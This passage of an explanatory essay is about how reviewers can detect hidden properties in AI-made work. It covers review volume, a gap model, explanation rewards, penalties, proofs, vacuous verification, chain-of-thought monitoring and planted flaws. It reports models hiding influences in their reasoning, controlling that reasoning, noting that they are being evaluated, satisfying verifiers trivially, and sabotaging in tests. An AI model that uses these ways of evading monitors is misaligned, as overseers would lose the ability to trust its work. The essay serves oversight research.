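None of this shows that models share knowledge of hidden properties. A model may rate a contract's wording highly without being able to tell why another model included a particular clause. Shared taste matters more for AI reviewers, which could rate AI-written work too highly even without any special knowledge of it.

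The weakest part of the argument today is therefore the assumption that the acting AI shares the authors' knowledge. This would be more plausible if one developer made most of the world's software and gave every agent access to a common store of transcripts. An institution that ran for centuries on copies of the same AI system, as in the argument for lock-in, would come closest to being a single author.

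### Whether reviewers keep up

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked its developers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The total had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

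| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the same period as the growth in volume, people commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures only capture problems that someone has noticed, and nobody would reverse the payroll program before 31 March. The company was also unusually favorable to AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it, so its experience may not be typical.

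Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for changes that did not. Longer changes may explain part of this decline, and Bodkin and colleagues say only that it suggests reduced attention. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share fell below 30%.

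Developers can review a change without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood its concepts less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned without AI. These developers were still learning, so the effect might be smaller for experts. In another experiment, which He and colleagues cite, developers found code that others had written with AI help no harder to maintain than code written without it.

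At some AI companies, people have largely stopped reading the code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as "roon" said there was really no choice but to have one instance of OpenAI's Astra model read what another had produced. An AI reviewer can keep up with the volume of code, but it may share the author's blind spots. Anthropic found that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

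Training can also make the remaining flaws harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train agents to satisfy human judges, a growing share of the agents' mistakes are the kind the judges are least likely to notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious flaws, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers miss 50 of the 100. If training then removes 45 of the obvious flaws, reviewers miss about 46 of the remaining 55. The work has fewer flaws, but reviewers now miss 83% of them, up from 50%.

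### Records, tests and proofs

AI could also make the world easier to review than it is now. When a programmer leaves a firm, often nobody still there knows why a strange line of code was written. A coding agent can save a transcript of the request it received, the files it read, the commands it ran and the approaches it tried and abandoned. Such a transcript provides much of a design record, and most existing software has nothing like it. It may still omit or misstate the agent's reasons.

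AI also makes testing cheaper. Few firms would have paid someone to test a payroll program against every date in the next ten years, but an AI reviewer could write and run that test routinely. It can also repair old artifacts. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

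Formal verification goes further by using a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years of work, which would be far too expensive for most software. If AI systems could write these proofs cheaply, reviewers could insist on one for every important program.

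But a proof covers only what the specification states. If the specification requires the payroll program to pay everyone every month, a correct proof rules out the stop on 31 March. If it only requires the program to calculate taxes correctly, the program can meet the specification and still stop. Bowkis and colleagues classify proofs and experimental code as tasks with clear criteria for success, but a judgment about what a set of experiments implies has no such criteria. Most plans, contracts and messages are also hard to specify exactly, so AI is more likely to make review easier for software than for them.

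### A model with three factors

A simple model shows how these changes combine. Let $s$ be the share of consequences that run through AI-made artifacts, $m$ the fraction of the relevant properties that reviewers miss, and $k$ the fraction of those missed properties that the acting AI knows. The gap between the AI's knowledge and the reviewer's is then

$$G = s \times m \times k$$

The values below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured any of the three factors.

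| Situation | $s$ | $m$ | $k$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes little of the world | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| AI makes most of it | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Reviewers also miss half as much | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Reviewers also miss a quarter as much | 0.8 | 0.075 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Reviewers also miss twice as much | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.048 |
| AI systems also share most of their records | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.144 |

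If the share of AI-made artifacts quadruples and nothing else changes, the gap quadruples too. Halving what reviewers miss would remove two thirds of that increase, leaving the gap at twice its original size. To remove all of the increase, reviewers would have to miss only a quarter as much as before.

The share $s$ cannot exceed 1, so raising it from 0.2 can increase the gap at most fivefold. Raising the fraction $k$ from 0.1 could increase the gap up to tenfold. Whether AI systems pool what they know about their work may therefore matter more than how much of the world they build. Even 0.1 may be too high a value of $k$ for today's systems, because most instances cannot access other instances' records.

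The value of $k$ also depends on which properties the AI knows. Suppose it knows 10% of the relevant properties. If these are just as likely as others to escape reviewers, $k$ is 0.1. But if authors have deliberately hidden them all, they may all be among the 30% that reviewers miss. In that case $k$ is one third, and with $s$ at 0.8 the gap is 0.08 instead of 0.024.

The model counts every consequence equally, so a small gap can still include a disaster. It also assumes an AI system that knows a hidden property can work out that property's effects. This is more likely to be true of a stop date than of a contract clause.

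Keeping better records can widen or narrow the gap. If a developer saves every agent's transcripts where only other agents can read them, $k$ rises, but if reviewers can read and search them too, $m$ falls.

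## How a reviewer can recover what the author knows

A record helps a reviewer only if it contains what the author knew. The author may leave something out, so reviewers have looked for ways to reward the author for disclosing it. OpenAI's confessions are a recent attempt. Paul Christiano had earlier considered rewarding an action and its explanation together.

### Paying for explanations

Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, describes Christiano's proposal. The agent chooses an action and an explanation, and earns the reviewer's approval $V$ plus a payment for how much the explanation tells the reviewer about the action. If $I$ measures that information and $\lambda$ is the weight on it, the reward is

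$$V + \lambda I$$

The difficulty arises when a good explanation would lower the reviewer's approval. Suppose the payroll programmer has three options, with invented scores:

| Option | $V$ | $I$ | Reward if $\lambda = 1$ | Reward if $\lambda = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound program, explained | 9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Program with a stop date, date not mentioned | 9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Program with a stop date, date explained | −5 | 8 | 3 | 19 |

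With the smaller weight, the programmer loses by mentioning the date, and nothing favors the sound program over the silent one. With any weight above 2, the programmer does best by writing a program with a stop date, because that leaves more to reveal. The sound program never earns the programmer more than both alternatives, whatever the weight.

Saunders suggests that the reviewer score each action before reading its explanation, but using all earlier explanations, and give a separate reward only for new information. The first program with a stop date then earns approval of 9 plus a reward for the explanation, so the programmer should reveal the date. The second earns −5 and no extra reward, because the reviewer now knows to look for dates. Each program is a separate episode, so the programmer has no reason to do badly on one to do better on the next. The reviewer still rewards one bad program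 for each new trick, which is acceptable in training if nobody has to use the program.

This works only if explanations generalize. From the explanation "The program stops on 31 March", a reviewer can learn to examine every line that reads the date, in any program. For a string made by evaluating the one-way function $O(111x)$, the explanation is $x$, which settles the question only for that string. Saunders acknowledges that the method does not help with deceptive actions that nobody can explain in a general way. He also expects training to be harder, because the agent earns a reward for each kind of explanation only once. An agent may learn a trick before it can explain it, and until then the reviewer would not know about the trick. The method cannot find accidental bugs, since their author has nothing to explain.

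The reviewer can also ask follow-up questions. In *Monitoring monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) asked models such questions and let a monitor, an AI system that checks what another one does, read the reasoning behind the replies. This made the monitor better at judging the models' behavior.

### Punishing what is rarely caught

A reviewer who cannot rely on explanations may still be able to make cheating unprofitable. Saunders calls his method "improbable oversight" and quotes Jeremy Bentham's rule that a punishment must be larger the less certain it is. Suppose the author gains $g$ by cheating undetected, and the reviewer catches it with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $F$. Cheating loses on average if

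$$(1-p)g - pF < 0, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{g(1-p)}{p}$$

A reviewer who has a 1% chance of catching the plagiarist in the library needs a penalty above $99g$. A reviewer who runs the payroll program on 10 random dates out of 3,650 needs a penalty above $364g$.

The method suits hidden properties that the reviewer would recognize after looking in the right place, such as plagiarism or a stop date. The author must also know that it is cheating and understand the penalty, so the method does little about accidental bugs.

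The penalty fails to deter cheating when the probability of detection, $p$, is cryptographically small. In Christiano's oracle model, an author who cheats with a random string of 100 bits has a detection probability of about $8 \times 10^{-19}$, even if the reviewer makes a trillion guesses. The penalty would have to exceed about $1.3 \times 10^{18}$ times the gain. An agent that learns from experience would almost certainly never encounter this penalty, since even if it cheated a billion times in training, the chance of the reviewer catching it at least once would be less than one in a billion. The agent would have to work out the danger by reasoning, and Saunders does assume that it can model the reward correctly.

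False accusations also become ruinous. If the reviewer wrongly accuses an honest author once in a billion times, the author's expected loss is more than a billion times what a cheat would gain, so the author would do better to refuse the work. With the library's 1% detection rate and a penalty of $99g$, an honest author's expected loss at the same error rate is only about a ten-millionth of $g$.

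Even with moderate penalties, an author unsure whether its work breaks a rule may make poor choices. Saunders imagines an agent that could write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident, so the agent may choose the blog post even if the essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. It also has an incentive to choose work in which any faults would be hardest to detect. The reviewer could remove this incentive by matching each penalty to the exact chance of detection, but Saunders calls it unrealistic to assume that anyone knows that chance. He suggests using a low estimate, which would solve only part of the problem.

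### Demanding a proof

A reviewer can reject anything submitted without a proof instead of trying to catch dishonest authors. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. The author delivers a program with a proof that it obeys a stated rule, and the recipient runs a checker on the proof. The recipient does not need to trust the author or know how it found the proof. The method rules out both deliberate and accidental flaws, but only if someone has stated exactly what the program must do.

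Language models are making such proofs easier to write. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs, usually allowing five attempts. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language with a largely automatic proof checker, 44% in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the author writes out more of the proof. The success rate on a simpler task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Most tasks involved a single function, so these rates are weak evidence about an entire payroll system. Bursuc and colleagues also had to screen the answers for cheating, such as using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

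A proof that a program meets its specification guarantees little if the specification requires little. Suppose a program must return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets the specification, even when the list is 5, 3, 7. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) gave this example in *Verified but Vacuous* and measured how often a similar gap appears in practice. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs and tested it on a standard set of short Python tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs came with any guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% tied a guarantee to a definition in a specification.

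The verifier had mainly established that the remaining programs were well formed and would finish. The earlier method's instructions had not asked for promises about results, so the low figures do not show that the model failed at its task. The 1.9% could also be too low, because a promise can be useful without referring to a separate definition. But at most 5.3% of accepted programs had a useful promise.

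Vempaty and colleagues' method accepts only programs that tie a promise to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of Rust tasks and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues treat these failure rates as a rough measure of how often a specification fails to capture what the user wanted, assuming the tests and software tools are correct.

In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call it "vacuous verification" when a model satisfies the verifier with a trivial specification. They guarded against this by also checking the programs on an outside debugging platform. An author who writes both the program and its specification can word the specification so that it allows a hidden property, so the reviewer should write the specification or at least test it. Vempaty and colleagues recommend running it on answers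 already known to be wrong. For example, a specification for finding the largest number fails this test if it accepts 0 as the largest of 5, 3 and 7.

### Taking choices away from the author

When nobody can state exactly what a good product is, the reviewer can reduce what the author gets to decide. For the string that must *not* equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$, Arbital considers giving the author an incentive to choose its string in a provably random way. The reviewer could also supply the bits itself. If neither side trusts the other, the author can commit to some bits without showing them, and the reviewer then announces its own. They write 0 wherever the two sets of bits agree and 1 elsewhere. The result is random as long as either side chose at random. The author has to commit first, because if it saw the reviewer's bits it could choose its own to produce any string it liked. Such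 commitments usually rely on one-way functions, which an author can also use to hide a property it has chosen.

Another idea is to reward the author for being unpredictable. An author who produces only bad strings has at most $2^{125}$ to choose from, or 125 bits of randomness, while an honest author has 256 bits. But the reviewer sees one string at a time and would need a second model to estimate how likely the author was to produce it. A comment on *Informed oversight through an entropy maximization objective* points out that this model could not distinguish good outputs from bad ones either, for the same reason the reviewer cannot.

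Provable randomness can help a bank assign mortgages to CDOs, because an honest bank does not need any particular assignment. Arbital doubts that it helps with very different problems. In a payroll program, nearly every choice matters, and a program made of random lines of code would not work.

The reviewer can instead fix the process and leave the author only the choices that require it. Suppose the reviewer supplies a picture generator and its random starting values, and the author supplies a description of 50 words from a vocabulary of 30,000. The reviewer can generate the picture again and reject any version that differs. The author is left with about

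$$50 \times \log_2 30{,}000 \approx 744 \text{ bits}$$

of freedom, while an unrestricted picture of a million pixels could have millions. That is still enough for a short message, but the message would have to be in the choice of words, which the reviewer can replace with a paraphrase.

A fixed process can also keep a design record the author does not write, such as a library's log of the books each reader opens. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) recommends a file for each decision that AI influences. The file would record the inputs that materially shaped the outcome and where they came from, in a form a reviewer can verify. To keep the work manageable, it would be required only where a model's output changed a consequential step.

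Logs don't record everything the author knows, however. A language model may reproduce a novel from its training data without opening any file. A log might also show that the payroll programmer consulted a calendar, but not why it chose 31 March.

### Reading the model's reasoning

The reason for choosing 31 March may appear in a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working out an answer. Not every reviewer can read it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models provide only summaries of this text, and Google's programming interface returns only a cryptographically signed marker. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends giving the full text to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

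Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which readable reasoning can misrepresent what the model did, and a test for each:

- The model may justify an answer it had already settled on. Researchers can add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need to write the text in order to compute the answer, although the words do not describe the computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the answer suffers as expected.
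- The model may hide information in its exact wording. Researchers can reword the text without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse.

None of the three leading developers that Davies and Bearman examined publishes results from a full set of such tests.

Some researchers had argued that reasoning becomes reliable when a model cannot solve the task without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult medical diagnoses. They gave models the same cases with and without one detail about the patient and compared how often the diagnosis was correct. If a model is right 40% of the time without the detail and 50% with it, then the detail influenced at least

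$$\frac{50 - 40}{50} = 20\%$$

of the correct answers. They then considered only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence.

For example, a model might need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single internal step. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to be more revealing when the hidden consideration takes many consecutive steps. If they are right, a reviewer would be more likely to notice an elaborate plan than a simple decision to stop on 31 March. Their evidence comes from harmless tasks and four Qwen and Gemma models, so larger models may behave differently.

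OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a much more capable model. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning revealed substantially less about its behavior than that of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. When both models wrote at length, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

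Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking can. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

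Astra does not necessarily use this ability to mislead people. OpenAI reports that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions, and the clearest evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it was told to evade. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which fits Bürger and colleagues' expectation that long plans are harder to conceal than simple influences. But Astra can do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so it needs to write out fewer of its plans. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describing the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring as "progressively diminishing".

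Davies and Bearman warn that penalizing particular content in a model's reasoning may teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its behavior. A reviewer who both reads the reasoning and trains the model against it may therefore gradually lose evidence of what the model intends.

Reading a model's activations would let a reviewer avoid relying on what the model writes. Arbital notes, though, that seeing an agent's thoughts requires some understanding of how that agent works. *Beyond Training* describes this kind of monitoring as still being researched, and tools for reading or changing activations added little in the AuditBench experiments.

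### Planting known flaws

To find out how much it misses, a reviewing team can put an author on its own side. One member plants flaws in test material and gives it to colleagues who don't know where they are. The planter has an authorship advantage over them, and so can measure what they find. In the 1970s the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed using planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain in a program. Suppose reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws and 30 that nobody planted. If they find real flaws at the same 75% rate, the program had about

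$$\frac{30}{0.75} = 40$$

real flaws, of which 10 remain.

The estimate is accurate only if planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If the 30 real flaws that reviewers found were just 25% of the total, the program had 120 and 90 remain. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. Reviewers who find all 20 planted flaws can be 95% confident only that they would find more than about 86% of similar ones.

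OpenAI's tests of Astra used a related method. In some, the experimenters introduced a change, such as a hint, and asked a monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. They knew the hint was there, but not whether it had changed any particular answer, since the model might have given the same one anyway. Bürger and colleagues therefore draw conclusions about groups of answers, not individual ones.

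Experimenters can be surer of the truth if they tell a model to do something specific and then check whether it did. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding work and a secret sabotage task in an isolated environment, then removed the secret instructions from the transcript before showing it to the monitors. Monitors shown the model's actions detected significantly more sabotage than those shown only its reasoning.

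Saunders, in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, suggests a simpler experiment. An agent alters data to conceal a sensitive fact while keeping the rest as close as possible to the original. The overseer sees the correct answers for half a batch and tries to infer the others. Since the experimenters know all the answers, they can measure how much the altered data still reveals.

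An AI reviewer that recognizes a test might search more carefully than usual, so these measurements may not carry over to ordinary work. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, found that the reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's, both at the same high reasoning setting. Mixing planted flaws into real work makes them harder to recognize, but someone must then keep a list of them and remove every one before anybody uses the product.

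Planted flaws also test only for problems the planter has thought of, but they can still show when inspection is useless. If a planter mixed strings made from $O(111x)$ with random ones, reviewers would probably do no better than chance at telling them apart. They would then know to ask for $x$ if they wanted such strings, or to supply the random bits themselves if they did not.
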